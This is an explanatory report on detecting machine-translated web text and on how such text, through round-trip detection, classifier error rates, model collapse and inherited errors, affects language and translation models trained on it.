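Translation software tends to produce the same wording repeatedly. If it translates a human-written Spanish text into English and back, it replaces many of the writer's word choices. A text that the software itself produced changes less, because it already contains the software's usual wording.

For example, a Spanish writer's *a fin de cuentas* might become "at the end of the day" in English and *al final del día* when translated back into Spanish. A Spanish page that already has *al final del día* could go through both translations unchanged.

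Nguyen-Son and colleagues turned this into a detector with three steps:

1. Translate the text into another language and back.
2. Measure how many words and word sequences the result shares with the input, using BLEU, a standard measure of overlap between two texts.
3. Give the scores to a classifier that has learned from texts of known origin.

In the worked example, a human-written sentence came back with "suitable" changed to "appropriate" and "viewpoint" to "point of view". The overlap was 0.73 for single words and 0.55 for four-word sequences. The machine-translated version of the same sentence scored 0.96 on both, because only its first word had changed, from "When" to "Once".

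The test used English sentences from the European Parliament and Google's English translations of the French versions. The method was right 75.0% of the time with French as the intermediate language. It scored lower with Spanish, but still better than any earlier method, so a dataset builder doesn't need to know the original language.

Google's system produced both the test translations and the round trips, which favours the method. Text translated by a different system would probably change more in the round trip. To address this, Yemanberhan and colleagues describe a 2021 follow-up that can send each text through several systems. They also note that researchers have mostly tested such methods on high-resource languages. In a language that software translates badly, the round trip may garble every text, whether a person or a machine produced it.

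Checking a million documents requires two million translations, or more if the builder uses several systems. The method is therefore suited to checking a sample, or to rechecking pages flagged by a method that needs less computation.

### A comparison of detectors in four languages

Yemanberhan and colleagues ran the broadest recent test of text-only detectors. The error rates used earlier to show how to correct a count come from this test. It covers English, Spanish, and two languages with fewer resources, Afrikaans and Swahili. The texts are EU legislation, medical material from the World Health Organization, conversational sentences, and FLORES+, a standard translation benchmark.

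Seven systems translated the English and Spanish test material. Four are open models: the dedicated translation system NLLB-200-3.3B and three small general language models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. The other three are GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. For Afrikaans and Swahili, only the open models supplied translations.

The study compares two kinds of detector. The first is a general language model prompted to label a text as human or machine translation. The study tested GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 both without examples ("zero-shot") and with six labelled examples ("few-shot"). The second is a classifier fine-tuned from either XLM-R or a similar model, mDeBERTa. For English and Spanish, each classifier trained on 110,000 examples of EU legislation, with machine translations from the four open models only. For Afrikaans and Swahili, the classifiers trained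 on 3,000 examples per language from FLORES+.

Each classifier had one version for single sentences and another for passages of up to 300 tokens, usually two to five sentences. The table gives balanced accuracy, the average of human recall and MT recall. Guessing would score 50%.

| Test texts | Best prompted model, zero-shot | mDeBERTa, sentences | mDeBERTa, passages | XLM-R, sentences | XLM-R, passages |
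|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English, EU legislation | 49% | 66% | 80% | 71% | 66% |
| English, medical | 53% | 52% | 74% | 51% | 86% |
| English, conversational | 57% | 58% | 76% | 54% | 80% |
| Spanish, EU legislation | 74% | 65% | 69% | 64% | 77% |
| Spanish, medical | 71% | 67% | 78% | 66% | 80% |
| Afrikaans, FLORES+ | 57% | 67% | 97% | 64% | 87% |
| Afrikaans, conversational | 57% | 67% | 94% | 75% | 80% |
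| Swahili, FLORES+ | 52% | 66% | 73% | 64% | 75% |
| Swahili, conversational | 62% | 59% | 62% | 55% | 84% |

The prompted models were of little use in English. They correctly labelled 68% to 90% of the human translations, but only because they labelled nearly everything as human. In the zero-shot test, they identified between 14% and 30% of the English machine translations.

The models did better in Spanish, where they caught 56% to 60% of machine translations and beat the fine-tuned classifiers on single sentences. But with six examples in the prompt, they caught only 25% to 41%, and Yemanberhan and colleagues suspect that the models are sensitive to the exact prompt. All three models date from 2025, so newer ones may do better, but a builder should test them before relying on them.

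The fine-tuned classifiers improved a lot with longer passages, with one exception. Given a single sentence of English medical text, they did little better than guessing, but XLM-R reached 86% with passages. On English legislation, the kind of text it was trained on, XLM-R did worse with passages. The study doesn't explain why, so a builder can't assume that a longer passage always helps.

Both classifiers detected a smaller share of translations from GPT-5, Gemini and Claude than from the four systems in their training data, by 6 to 12 percentage points in all twenty comparisons. XLM-R's recall on English medical passages, for example, fell from 99% to 93%. Unfamiliarity may explain only part of the gap, because the three new systems are also much larger models and probably translate better.

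A web corpus contains many translations from systems older than any of these seven. A classifier has not been trained on those systems' output either, though their translations may be easier to detect because they are worse.

### Detection by translation quality

Yemanberhan and colleagues also scored the machine translations with COMET, a model that predicts human quality ratings by comparing a translation with its source and a human reference. They divided the translations into three quality levels and calculated how many each detector caught at each level.

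| Detector | Low quality | Medium quality | High quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4, few-shot | 46% | 25% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, few-shot | 45% | 24% | 15% |
| GPT-5, few-shot | 46% | 25% | 16% |
| mDeBERTa, sentences | 73% | 74% | 76% |
| XLM-R, sentences | 70% | 69% | 74% |
| mDeBERTa, passages | 88% | 74% | 55% |
| XLM-R, passages | 82% | 80% | 83% |

The prompted models and mDeBERTa on passages mostly catch bad translations and miss good ones. The other three detectors catch about the same share at every quality level. The figures combine all the languages, so part of mDeBERTa's decline may come from differences between languages.

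Two passage classifiers with similar overall recall can therefore leave very different translations in a corpus. Suppose a corpus contains 300 machine translations, 100 at each quality level. The mDeBERTa classifier would miss 83, including 45 high-quality ones (54%), while XLM-R would miss 55, including 17 high-quality ones (31%).

mDeBERTa's bias is useful if the builder only wants to remove bad text. It is a problem for an audit, because a detector that depends on translation quality will find less machine translation each year as systems improve, even if the true share is rising. A detector like XLM-R is better for measuring how much text was machine-translated.

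Quality here refers only to the translation step. A Spanish page that accurately repeats the faulty captions' "fifty days" could therefore score very well, and mDeBERTa would be less likely to flag it than a clumsy translation of what the adviser actually said.

### What a filter removes

A detector with high recall can still make a poor filter. XLM-R on English medical passages had the highest balanced accuracy of any English test in the study, and it caught 93% of the translations by unfamiliar systems. Its false-positive rate follows from two other published figures. Balanced accuracy was 0.86, and average MT recall over all seven systems was about 0.96:

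human recall = 2 × 0.86 − 0.96 = 0.76

false-positive rate = 1 − 0.76 = 0.24

The study's appendix gives the human recall directly as 0.755, which makes the false-positive rate 0.245, so the two agree apart from rounding.

Suppose a builder applies this detector to a million documents, of which 10% are machine-translated, and the error rates carry over.

| | Documents | Flagged and removed | Kept |
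|---|---|---|---|
| Machine-translated | 100,000 | 93,000 | 7,000 |
| Human | 900,000 | 216,000 | 684,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 309,000 | 691,000 |

Only 30% of the text the filter removes is machine-translated. Filtering reduces the share of machine translation in the corpus from 10% to 1%, but it also removes almost a quarter of the human text. The formula for correcting a detector's count would still give the right total, but it can't be used to identify which of the 309,000 flags are wrong.

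The result depends mainly on the false-positive rate, because there are nine times as many human documents as machine translations. With recall still at 93%, these are the results for lower rates:

| False-positive rate | Human documents removed | Share of removed documents that are machine-translated |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 216,000 | 30% |
| 10% | 90,000 | 51% |
| 5% | 45,000 | 67% |
| 1% | 9,000 | 91% |

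A builder can also get better results from the same detector by first using site-level signs to choose which documents to check. Suppose 50,000 of the million documents come from sites with more than ten language editions, and 80% of those documents are machine-translated. If the builder ran the detector on only these documents, it would flag 37,200 machine translations and 2,400 human documents, so 94% of its flags would be correct. The builder would miss the 60,000 machine translations on other sites, but would lose far less human text than by running the detector on all million documents.

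### Text first written in the language

All the human texts in the study by Yemanberhan and colleagues were translations, so the study provides no error rate for text first written in the language. The figure of 216,000 in the filtering example is therefore based on the assumption that the detector treats an American's blog post like a human translation of a World Health Organization text.

The true number could be much lower, because original writing contains no translationese. It could also be higher for some kinds of text. Nobody can predict how a classifier trained only on EU legislation will label recipes, song lyrics or arguments about football.

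Valentini and colleagues did test original text, with a different classifier. Their English classifier made about 10 mistakes on 1,600 test passages, 800 of them original. Even if all 10 were original passages flagged as translations, the false-positive rate would be about 1.3%. On the cleaner data, the same calculation gives an upper limit of about 12%. These figures are encouraging, but they apply to long passages of parliamentary speech and to a classifier that also flags human translations.

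That classifier would also remove some chatbot prose. It flagged 60% of the passages that Gemini wrote directly in German and 38% of Llama's.

Builders can measure the missing error rate themselves by using site-level signs as labels. Katz and colleagues tested their program for telling Hebrew from Yiddish in a similar way. They compared its output with the language codes in 50,030 web addresses, which the program had not seen, and the two agreed 99.6% of the time. A builder could run a translation detector over pages from verified native sites to count its false alarms, and over sites with 25 language editions to measure its recall. The recall figure would be less dependable, because a detector that catches machine-translated casino pages may still miss a machine-translated sermon.

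In low-resource languages, even supposedly native text may be translated. Valentini and colleagues trained a Pashto classifier that was right only 87.5% of the time. They suspect some of the Wikipedia articles in its "native" training data were translations.

### Post-edited translations

Many translators start from a machine translation and correct it, which is called post-editing. Suppose a Spanish-speaking member of the farmers' association replaces *al final del día* with *a fin de cuentas*, fixes two verbs and leaves the rest of the page unchanged. If a detector can only label text as human or machine, neither label is correct for that page.

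Post-editing doesn't reliably remove the signs of translation. Yemanberhan and colleagues cite Toral (2019), who found that post-edited text has stronger translationese than text that people translated unaided. A detector may therefore flag a careful post-edited translation even if it is accurate and pleasant to read.

This also affects the measured error rates. Yemanberhan and colleagues couldn't confirm that the human translations in their data were free of post-editing. Suppose that 10% of the human medical passages were post-edited and that XLM-R flagged 93% of those. Its false-positive rate on unaided human translations would then be about 16%, not the measured 24%. If the training data also contained post-edited translations, the classifier learned to label some lightly corrected machine output as human.

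Wikipedia's Content Translation tool, which publishes the machine's draft alongside the editor's changes, could provide better test data. A researcher could group articles by the share of the draft that the editor changed, run a detector on each group, and find how much editing it takes before the detector stops flagging the text. The detector's builder could then explain what a flag means, for example that an editor probably changed less than a fifth of the machine's words.

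## Effects on language and translation models

Software translated the adviser's talk into Spanish, and whether that matters to the builder of a Spanish corpus depends on what a model learns from such pages. The experiments seem to conflict. English models trained on translations do worse than models trained on text that people wrote in English, but models for Tamil, Basque and several other languages have improved with translated text. These experiments used translations, not transcripts, so they are only indirect evidence about pages like the adviser's English captions, which contain wrong words but no trace of another language. Speech recognisers trained on machine transcripts have other problems, which their developers can investigate using the audio.

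### English models trained on translations

Kunz trained English models with 125 million parameters, tiny by current standards, on FineTranslations, the collection of foreign-language web pages that a Google model translated into English. Each model learned from pages translated from one of 24 languages, from Swedish to Zulu. A baseline model learned from FineWeb, a collection of ordinary English web text. Kunz trained one set of models on 100 MB of text each and another on 1 GB each, though five of the languages had less than 1 GB available.

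Kunz ran two kinds of test. The first measures perplexity, or how badly a model predicts a text. A perplexity of 15 means the model is on average as uncertain as if it were choosing among 15 equally likely next tokens. The second uses pairs of sentences that differ in one point of grammar, such as "These ewes graze" and "These ewes grazes". A model is right if it assigns the correct sentence a higher probability, so random guessing would score 50%.

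| Test, after training on 1 GB | Native English | Best translated corpus | Its source language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on Wikibooks | 12.7 | 14.2 | Estonian |
| Perplexity on Wikivoyage | 15.6 | 16.9 | Maltese |
| Perplexity on Wikinews | 11.8 | 13.3 | Swahili and Urdu |
| Perplexity on FineWeb | 15.3 | 21.0 | Swedish |
| Grammatical judgements | 75.4% | 74.4% | Swedish |

The FineWeb row overstates the harm. The baseline was trained on one part of FineWeb and Kunz tested it on the other, which gave it an advantage. On that test, the best translated corpus gave a perplexity 37% higher than the baseline's. On the three wiki sources, which resemble neither kind of training text as closely, the gap was 8% to 13%.

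The grammar gap is small for Swedish but larger for most other languages. Models trained on the 19 translated corpora with a full gigabyte of text averaged 72.4%, three points below the baseline, and the model trained on translations from Javanese scored lowest at 69.0%. With only 100 MB of text, the models trained on translations from Swedish, Tamil and Northern Sámi scored slightly above the baseline, so translated text seems to reduce a model's grammatical knowledge only when the model has enough text to learn much grammar.

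At 1 GB, models tended to do better on grammar if the source language's sentence structure resembled that of English. The correlation was 0.61, rising to 0.74 for subject-verb agreement. Tamil was an exception, coming second even though its structure is very unlike that of English.

The 100 MB sample of native English contained about 836,000 different word forms, while the translated samples contained between 351,000 and 611,000. Some of the difference may come from people's misspellings, which translation models correct. Among the translated corpora, more varied vocabulary went with better perplexity at 100 MB but not at 1 GB.

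Translation quality was the best predictor of perplexity. Kunz tested how well the Google model translated a standard set of sentences from each language. At 1 GB, those scores had a correlation of −0.86 with perplexity on the wiki texts, so languages with better translation tended to have lower perplexity. The translation scores were almost unrelated to grammar scores. A stronger translation system might therefore close much of the perplexity gap without changing the grammar gap.

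The main confound is that the corpora differ in subject as well as wording. In 10 MB samples, software found 45,654 names of people in the text translated from Telugu and 24,694 in native English. A model trained on a lot of Telugu news may predict an English travel guide badly because its training data rarely covered the subject. Translation quality is also hard to separate from subject, since systems tend to translate well from languages that have plenty of clean, varied web text.

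Kunz also trained each model on a single kind of text. A web corpus might be 10% or 30% machine-translated, and the effect of such a mixture can't be inferred from models trained on 0% or 100% translated text. Translating into English is easier than translating out of it, so Kunz regards the results as close to the best that translated data can do.

### Translations for languages with little text

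Developers usually translate from English into languages that have less text. *Scaling, Simplification, and Adaptation* (Velasco and Roque, 2025) reports that Doshi and colleagues tried this in 2024 for Indian languages, using models of 28 and 85 million parameters, and found translated text competitive with native text. The same study also produced a result that seems to conflict with this one. When Doshi and colleagues translated into English instead, the models' grammatical judgements got worse, as Kunz notes.

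Later results are mostly consistent with earlier ones. Wang and colleagues (2025) translated educational English web pages into nine languages. Models trained on these translations performed about as well as models trained on native text. *TransBERT* (2026) summarises a 2023 study of Basque in which a model trained only on translations from Spanish did no better than one trained only on native text, but adding the translations to the native text helped.

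Velasco and Roque translated English text into Indonesian and Tamil with OPUS-MT, a family of small open translation systems. They trained models of up to 774 million parameters on native text only, on translations only, or on translations followed by a smaller amount of native text. The table gives the accuracy of the largest models.

| Test | Native only | Translated only | Translated, then native |
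|---|---|---|---|
| Indonesian grammar | 57.4% | 49.7% | 54.5% |
| Indonesian sentiment | 63.7% | 62.6% | 63.7% |
| Indonesian inference | 56.6% | 61.6% | 61.4% |
| Indonesian toxicity | 54.7% | 45.2% | 48.3% |
| Tamil grammar | 70.9% | 62.8% | 72.8% |
| Tamil sentiment | 86.2% | 90.6% | 92.1% |
| Tamil inference | 43.4% | 43.6% | 45.6% |

The models in the last column were trained on far less native text than those in the first, with 1 billion tokens instead of 4.3 billion for Indonesian and 2.5 billion instead of 5 billion for Tamil. They still matched or beat the native-only models on most tests. When trained on translations alone, the Indonesian model scored no better than guessing on grammar, and a billion tokens of native text recovered more than half of the loss.

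Toxicity detection is the clear exception. Recognising an insult requires knowing how Indonesians insult each other, which a model can't learn from translated English web pages. The sentiment and inference results may also make translated training data look slightly better than it is, because Velasco and Roque prepared every model for those tests with example questions they had translated from English.

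In one experiment, a language model simplified the English before translation, on the theory that simpler sentences would be translated with fewer errors. Models trained on the resulting translations predicted native text worse at every size, probably because the simplified text was less varied.

In *MultiSynt/MT*, a much larger experiment from July 2026, Idahl, Tiedemann and colleagues translated 100 billion tokens of high-quality English web text into 36 languages. They then trained models of about 2 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, using either the translations or web text collected in the same language. Averaged over Danish, Dutch, Italian, Portuguese and Swedish, the models trained on translations scored about 15% higher on standard benchmarks and needed only 28 billion tokens to match the other models' final score.

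The result doesn't show that translation improves text. Idahl and colleagues took their English text from the top band of a quality classifier, and they say this could account for the whole gain. The comparison corpus, HPLT v2, is mostly native text but also contains some unlabelled machine translation. They trained each model only once, so they did not measure how much scores vary by chance.

The results differed for Norwegian. Models trained on native text did better throughout training at completing Norwegian idioms and answering quiz questions from the national broadcaster, and they also did better on average across a large set of Norwegian tests. Later in training, the models trained on translations did better on Norwegian adaptations of two English-language tests of common sense and science.

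Most standard benchmarks can't detect clumsy wording. Idahl and colleagues trained Swedish models on text from three translation systems, and the models were indistinguishable on multiple-choice questions. A language model that compared the fluency of the trained models' writing favoured those trained on output from better translation systems. It rated all of them at least equal to a model trained on native text. Human raters, however, chose the native-trained model more often in five of the six languages with at least 20 judgements. There were only 482 judgements in total, half of them for Swedish, so this disagreement needs more testing before it can be considered a finding.

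*Scaling Synthetic Pre-training Data and Evaluation for Indic LLMs* (2026) presents a corpus of 2.8 trillion tokens in 22 Indian languages, built using translation from English as one of the main methods. The paper cautions that volume alone doesn't guarantee useful data.

### Why the results differ

The effect of translated text depends a lot on how much native text is available, just as the effect of machine transcripts on speech recognisers depends on the supply of human transcripts. Kunz gave every model the same amount of text, so each translated page replaced a native one. But people building a Tamil or Basque corpus often have no new native page to use instead, so they can only go without or repeat one they already have.

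The measured effect of translated text depends just as much on the choice of test. Models learn facts and reasoning about as well from translated text as from its source, and multiple-choice benchmarks test those abilities. Many of these benchmarks are also translated from English, which favours models trained on translated text. Models trained on native text do better on tests of idiom, insults, local knowledge and, usually, grammar. A developer who looks only at the benchmark average could wrongly conclude that translated text does no harm.

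Translation quality matters less consistently. In Kunz's experiment it was the best predictor of perplexity. But the Tamil translations helped even though the system that produced them scored 4.6 on BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference translation, against 38.7 for Indonesian. The system was certainly not good, but it was better than its score suggests, because Tamil builds long words out of many parts and BLEU gives no credit for nearly right words.

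None of the favourable studies tested unlabelled web translations. The researchers chose good English sources, picked the translation system and knew which texts were translations. Thompson and colleagues found that text available in many languages on the open web tends to start as low-quality advice articles, which different systems have translated over the years. The most effective recipe in Velasco and Roque's study, training on native text last, also requires a developer to know which text is native. If 30% of the "native" Tamil is unlabelled machine translation, the stage meant to correct the effects of translated text will train the model on more of it.

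### Which side of a translation pair is the original

Translation systems learn from parallel data, and either side of a pair can be machine text. Suppose one pair matches the adviser's "at the end of the day, it's your flock" with the plug-in's Spanish version, which uses *al final del día*. Another matches a Spanish farmer's sentence containing *a fin de cuentas* with a clumsy machine translation into English. A system trained to translate from English into Spanish learns to write the Spanish side, so it learns machine Spanish from the plug-in's pair. The farmer's pair does little harm, because the system learns to produce a real Spanish sentence from slightly odd English.

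*Scaling Laws for Neural Machine Translation* (Ghorbani, Firat and colleagues, 2021) found that how much a system gains from being larger depends on which side of the test data is original text and which is a translation. When the target text was original, larger models predicted it better and their translations also scored higher on BLEU. When the target text was itself a translation, prediction kept improving with size, but BLEU stopped rising after a certain point. This may be partly a flaw in BLEU, since a larger model might write more natural sentences that match a stilted reference less closely. Either way, a test set whose target texts are translations can hide improvements in a model.

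Developers have long used machine translations in the harmless direction, as input rather than target output, through a method called back-translation. To build an English-to-Swahili system, they take sentences that people wrote in Swahili, translate them into English by machine, and train the system to produce the original Swahili from the English. Bathla, Singla and Singla (2026) tested this in *Back-Translation Still Matters*, using language models with 3 billion parameters. For Odia and Swahili, with only 1,000 human translation pairs, back-translation beat ordinary further training on the same native text by 7.7 to 16.4 points on an automatic quality score. In one set-up, it also beat a model that had ten times as many human pairs.

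Unlabelled web pairs usually do much more harm when a model is trained to translate out of English than into it. Most of the text that Thompson and colleagues traced was originally in English, so the machine translation is on the Spanish, Icelandic or Swahili side, which a model translating out of English learns to produce. A developer who knew which side was the original could use each pair in the direction that suits it, but parallel corpora taken from the web rarely record this.

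### A Yiddish model trained on verified text

After their audit of web-crawled Yiddish, Katz and colleagues assembled a replacement corpus of about 915 million words from nine sources they had checked. Almost 80% comes from digitised books, and most of the rest from two discussion forums. They then continued training Llama 3.1 8B, a general language model from Meta, on this corpus with some English mixed in.

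The resulting model averaged 62.6 across 14 tests, compared with 56.8 for the original Llama and 57.0 for the best other model of similar size. It gained most when translating into Yiddish. On sentences from Yiddish publications, it scored 75.3 for quality, compared with Llama's 59.6. It did worst relative to its rivals on two benchmarks that had been machine-translated into Yiddish.

Katz and colleagues also checked whether the model's Yiddish resembles that of native writers. Words of Hebrew or Aramaic origin made up 6.2% of content words in the human reference translations, 4.7% in the new model's output and 1.6% in Llama's. Llama tended to replace them with Germanic words or rephrase the sentence to avoid them. In a test of finding the dictionary form of irregular past participles, the new model was right 50.8% of the time and Llama 5.1%. The standard quality score barely reflects such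 losses, since its correlation with how many of the expected Hebrew-origin words a translation contained was only 0.23.

These are large improvements, but the experiment doesn't isolate the effect of removing machine translation. The new model was also trained on billions of extra tokens of Yiddish, much of it literature that no web crawl contains, which would probably improve any model. A fair test would train two copies of Llama on equal amounts of Yiddish web text, one with the machine translations and one without, but Katz and colleagues didn't run that comparison. Llama used few Hebrew-origin words, which fits their suspicion that it learned from machine-translated pages. But it used even fewer than those pages contain, so at least part of the explanation must be that Llama had too little Yiddish in its training data and filled the gaps with German.

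The verified corpus isn't free of machine error either, because software read the books from scanned pages.

### "Vegetative electron microscopy"

The best-known error of this kind is "vegetative electron microscopy", a meaningless phrase that may have come partly from a faulty scan. The real technique is scanning electron microscopy. *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers* (Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masri, 2025) reports that the phrase was in 22 papers by April 2025. It attributes the phrase to two unrelated accidents and its persistence to language models, but the evidence is much stronger for some of these steps than for others.

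One error came from scanning old journals. In a two-column article from 1959, the word "vegetative" is directly across from "electron microscopy", and software that reads straight across the page joins them into "vegetative electron microscopy". Anyone can check this against the page. Alexander Magazinov, a software engineer who hunts for fraudulent papers, speculated to Retraction Watch (2025), a site that reports on withdrawn research, that later authors got the phrase from this error.

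The other accident involves Persian, in which the words for "scanning" and "vegetative" differ by a single dot. Readers pointed this out in the comments on Retraction Watch's article, and Snoswell and colleagues used the similarity to explain two Iranian papers from 2017 and 2019. The explanation fits well, since most papers with the phrase have Iranian authors, but nobody has produced a Persian draft. An author may have typed the wrong dot, which a translation program would have translated faithfully, or a human translator may have misread the correct word. The case is therefore weaker evidence of a machine translation error than people often assume.

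The best-supported step is that language models reproduce the phrase "vegetative electron microscopy", because Snoswell and colleagues tested this by giving models snippets of the original papers to complete. GPT-3 consistently supplied the phrase, and the error persisted in GPT-4o and Claude 3.5. The older GPT-2 and BERT did not produce it.

They inferred from this difference, and from public information about the models' training data, that Common Crawl was the most likely route. That is reasonable, but model size could also explain the difference, since GPT-3 is over a hundred times larger than GPT-2 and larger models remember more rare phrases. The test also doesn't show whether GPT-3 learned the phrase from the bad scan, the Iranian papers, or both.

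In the last step, language models would put the phrase into new papers. The timing fits, since the phrase became more common in the 2020s, when researchers started using such models. The models can't have started it, because the papers from 2017 and 2019 are older than GPT-3. Retraction Watch describes the phrase as a fingerprint of paper mills, which are businesses that sell fake research. Paper mills also copy from one another without AI, so the phrase may have spread that way too. The publisher Elsevier at first defended the wording as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures" but later issued a correction.

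Investigators could trace this phrase because it is rare and absurd. If a model learned from the adviser's captions that ewes can go back on a treated field for fifty days, no search would find the mistake, because millions of correct sentences contain "fifty days".

### Model collapse

If models learn errors from machine text and then produce more of it, the errors could build up from one generation to the next. The best-known evidence comes from models that generate text freely. Shumailov and colleagues (2024) trained each generation of a model on the previous generation's output and found that quality and diversity declined, which they called model collapse.

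Sampling explains much of why rare expressions disappear, while common ones survive, when models learn from the output of earlier models. If an idiom occurs in one of every 1,000 sentences, and each generation learns from 1,000 sentences generated by the previous one, the chance that the idiom is missing from a given batch is 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%. When it is missing, the next model never sees it and can't pass it on to later generations.

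Models didn't collapse when Gerstgrasser and colleagues (2024) added each generation's output to the original human text instead of replacing that text. This set-up is closer than replacement to how developers build corpora, because old web pages mostly stay in Common Crawl's archive.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Theoretical Perspective*, worked out how much human text is enough. In their analysis, each generation trains on a mixture in which a proportion *α* is real data. The part of the error that comes from drifting away from real data has an upper limit proportional to:

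(1 − (1 − *α*)^*i*) / *α*

where *i* is the number of generations. If half the data is real, this never exceeds 2, however many generations follow. If a tenth is real, it never exceeds 10. As the real share approaches zero, the expression approaches *i*, so the limit rises with every generation. The result also assumes that the model is stable, in the sense that changing one original example has little effect on the output many generations later.

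On the web, many models learn from one another's output. Wei, Zhang and Zhang (2026), in *Stability and Diversity of Networked Self-Consuming Generative Ecosystems*, treat them as a network in which each connection represents how much one model learns from another. If disturbances weaken overall as they pass around the network's loops, a system near equilibrium returns to it. The models also become more alike. Wei and colleagues tested the theory on artificial data and small images, not on text.

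### What ties a translation to its source

Transcripts and translations should resist collapse better than freely generated text, because people keep supplying the content. Each time someone gives a talk about orf, a viral disease of sheep, the transcript brings the subject back into the corpus, even if the speech recogniser misspells the word in places.

Variety in wording is less protected than variety in facts. A model translating into Spanish may translate "at the end of the day" as *al final del día* or *a fin de cuentas*. If it always uses the first, the second becomes rarer in the next model's training data. The kind of collapse Shumailov and colleagues describe can therefore affect idioms and sentence patterns even while the facts stay just as varied.

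Training can also produce a model whose output is not a translation of its input. Aharon, Shaki and Kraus (2026), in *Ensemble Self-Training for Unsupervised Machine Translation*, trained a small Llama model to translate between English and Polish using back-translation alone, without any human translations. The loop often failed in one of two ways. In some runs the model learned to copy its input. An English sentence left unchanged is easy to turn back into the original, so copying meets the training goal perfectly without any translation. In other runs the model produced much the same output for any input, so the reverse direction had no information from which to recover the original sentence.

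Mixing in about 2% of randomly paired English and Polish sentences prevented both failures by showing the model which language to write. Models that could already translate well between English and French didn't need this. Real translation services start from good systems and human translations, so a total failure like this is unlikely on the web. But the experiment shows that checking a system only against its own output doesn't test whether its translations preserve meaning.

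### How inherited errors add up

A simple calculation shows when errors level off. Let *e* be the share of words in a system's output that are wrong. Some errors are new, which each system would make even after learning from perfect text. Others come from machine text in the training data. The next system's error rate is then:

next *e* = new error + (machine share × inheritance rate × *e*)

The machine share is the proportion of training text that came from the previous system. The inheritance rate is how much of an error in that text the next system repeats. If the product of these two is below 1, the error rate approaches a fixed level:

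final *e* = new error / (1 − machine share × inheritance rate)

The following examples use invented rates. The new error is always 4%. The system in generation 0 learned only from human text, so it starts at 4%.

| Machine share | Inheritance rate | Generation 1 | Generation 2 | Generation 5 | Generation 10 | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30% | 50% | 4.6% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% | 4.7% |
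| 60% | 80% | 5.9% | 6.8% | 7.6% | 7.7% | 7.7% |
| 90% | 90% | 7.2% | 9.9% | 15.1% | 19.0% | 21.1% |
| 100% | 100% | 8.0% | 12.0% | 24.0% | 44.0% | none |
| 90% | 120% | 8.3% | 13.0% | 29.3% | 66.6% | none |

When the machine share and inheritance rate are moderate, the error rate is close to its final level after two or three generations. The final level is most sensitive to changes in either value when both are high. Halving the machine share in the third row, from 90% to 45%, would lower the final level from 21.1% to 6.7%. With an inheritance rate of 100%, the recursion gives the same expression that Fu and colleagues derived, where *α* is the human share.

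An inheritance rate can exceed 100% because a model can exaggerate a habit in its training data. If machine translations use *al final del día* in 70% of cases and a system trained on them always chooses the likeliest wording, it will use the phrase in nearly 100%. This growth is limited because a phrase can't be used in more than 100% of cases.

The inheritance rate depends on the kind of error. As with pseudo-labels, it is high for mistakes that a system makes every time, such as translating an idiom literally, and close to zero for random ones. Translationese and other systematic errors are therefore the main ones at risk of building up. If the translations on the web come from several unrelated systems, only the errors peculiar to one system get diluted.

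The calculation also assumes that systems never improve. In practice, the new error has fallen over the years, and the final level falls in proportion. If the new error drops from 4% to 2%, every final level in the table halves. However, old translations remain in the archives and still pass their errors on to newer systems.

Nobody can say which row describes the web, because the inheritance rate is unknown. A developer could estimate it in a single generation by training a system on translations with a known set of recurrent errors and counting how many the system reproduces. Testing whether errors accumulate would take several generations and a realistic mixture of human text, translations by old and new systems, and new original text in each generation. Kunz and Idahl and colleagues studied only one generation, and the multi-generation work of Wei and colleagues used images. Perhaps nobody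 has run the full experiment on text yet.

Translations published by Idahl and colleagues could be used to test what happens when translation models are repeatedly retrained on machine output. The dataset contains translations of the same documents by several systems, aligned row by row. The smallest of those systems have under 100 million parameters, so retraining them repeatedly would be affordable. Idahl and colleagues also warn that future web crawls could pick up the dataset's 4.8 trillion tokens and add them to later models' training data, even though its metadata marks it as synthetic.

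## Deciding whether to keep, tag or remove the text

Suppose a detector flags the Spanish page of the adviser's talk as a machine translation. The corpus builder can remove the page, give it less weight in training, keep it with a tag that the model can see, or replace it with a better translation. The same options exist for the English captions, but removing those is riskier because they may be the only written record of what the adviser knows about grazing. If the Spanish page is removed, its content is still in the English version.

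| Option | Main advantage | Main cost | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove | Simple, with no change to training | Loses wrongly flagged human text and content that exists nowhere else | Translations into a language with plenty of native text |
| Give less weight | Limits the damage from wrong flags | Some faults stay in | Doubtful flags, and transcripts with scattered errors |
| Tag | Keeps the content and lets the model learn two styles separately | Requires reliable labels | Text whose origin is known |
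| Replace | Can correct the errors themselves | Requires computing time and the recording or a good source text | Transcripts with audio, and languages that software translates well |

### Giving flagged text less weight

Removing every flagged document treats doubtful flags the same as certain ones. In the earlier example of a million documents, a detector flagged 93,000 machine translations and 216,000 human documents. Removing them all reduces the share of machine translation from 10% to 1%. If the builder instead shows the model each flagged document a quarter as often as the others, the share falls to about 4%, and the loss is equivalent to 162,000 human documents instead of 216,000. If the detector outputs a probability, the builder can weight each document accordingly, giving almost no weight to near-certain machine translations and nearly full weight to doubtful ones.

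Weights can also apply to single words. A transcript with one wrong word in ten still has nine correct ones, which a filter throws away with the mistake. Keren, Zhou and Kalinli (2024), in *Token-Weighted RNN-T for Learning from Flawed Data*, avoided this loss when training speech recognisers. Training normally makes every token of the transcript more probable, given the audio and the preceding tokens. They multiplied each token's contribution by a weight λ:

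loss = −Σ λ × log(probability of the token)

λ = *c*^*α* / average of *c*^*α*

Here *c* is the confidence that an existing teacher model assigns to the token, and *α* controls how strongly that confidence affects the token's weight. Suppose the teacher gives "for" and "days" a confidence of 0.95 and "fifty" only 0.6. If the weights are scaled to average 1 over these three words, an *α* of 1 gives 1.14, 1.14 and 0.72. An *α* of 6 gives 1.45, 1.45 and 0.09, so the student model learns almost nothing from "fifty".

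To test the method, Keren and colleagues randomly repeated, deleted or replaced words in the transcripts of 10,000 hours of Facebook videos. A model trained on the original transcripts had a word error rate of 23.2%.

| Corrupted words in the training transcripts | No weights | One weight per utterance | One weight per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 27.3% | 25.9% | 23.3% |
| 20% | 31.9% | 29.1% | 25.2% |
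| 30% | 35.0% | 31.7% | 27.1% |
| 40% | 42.1% | 35.1% | 30.1% |

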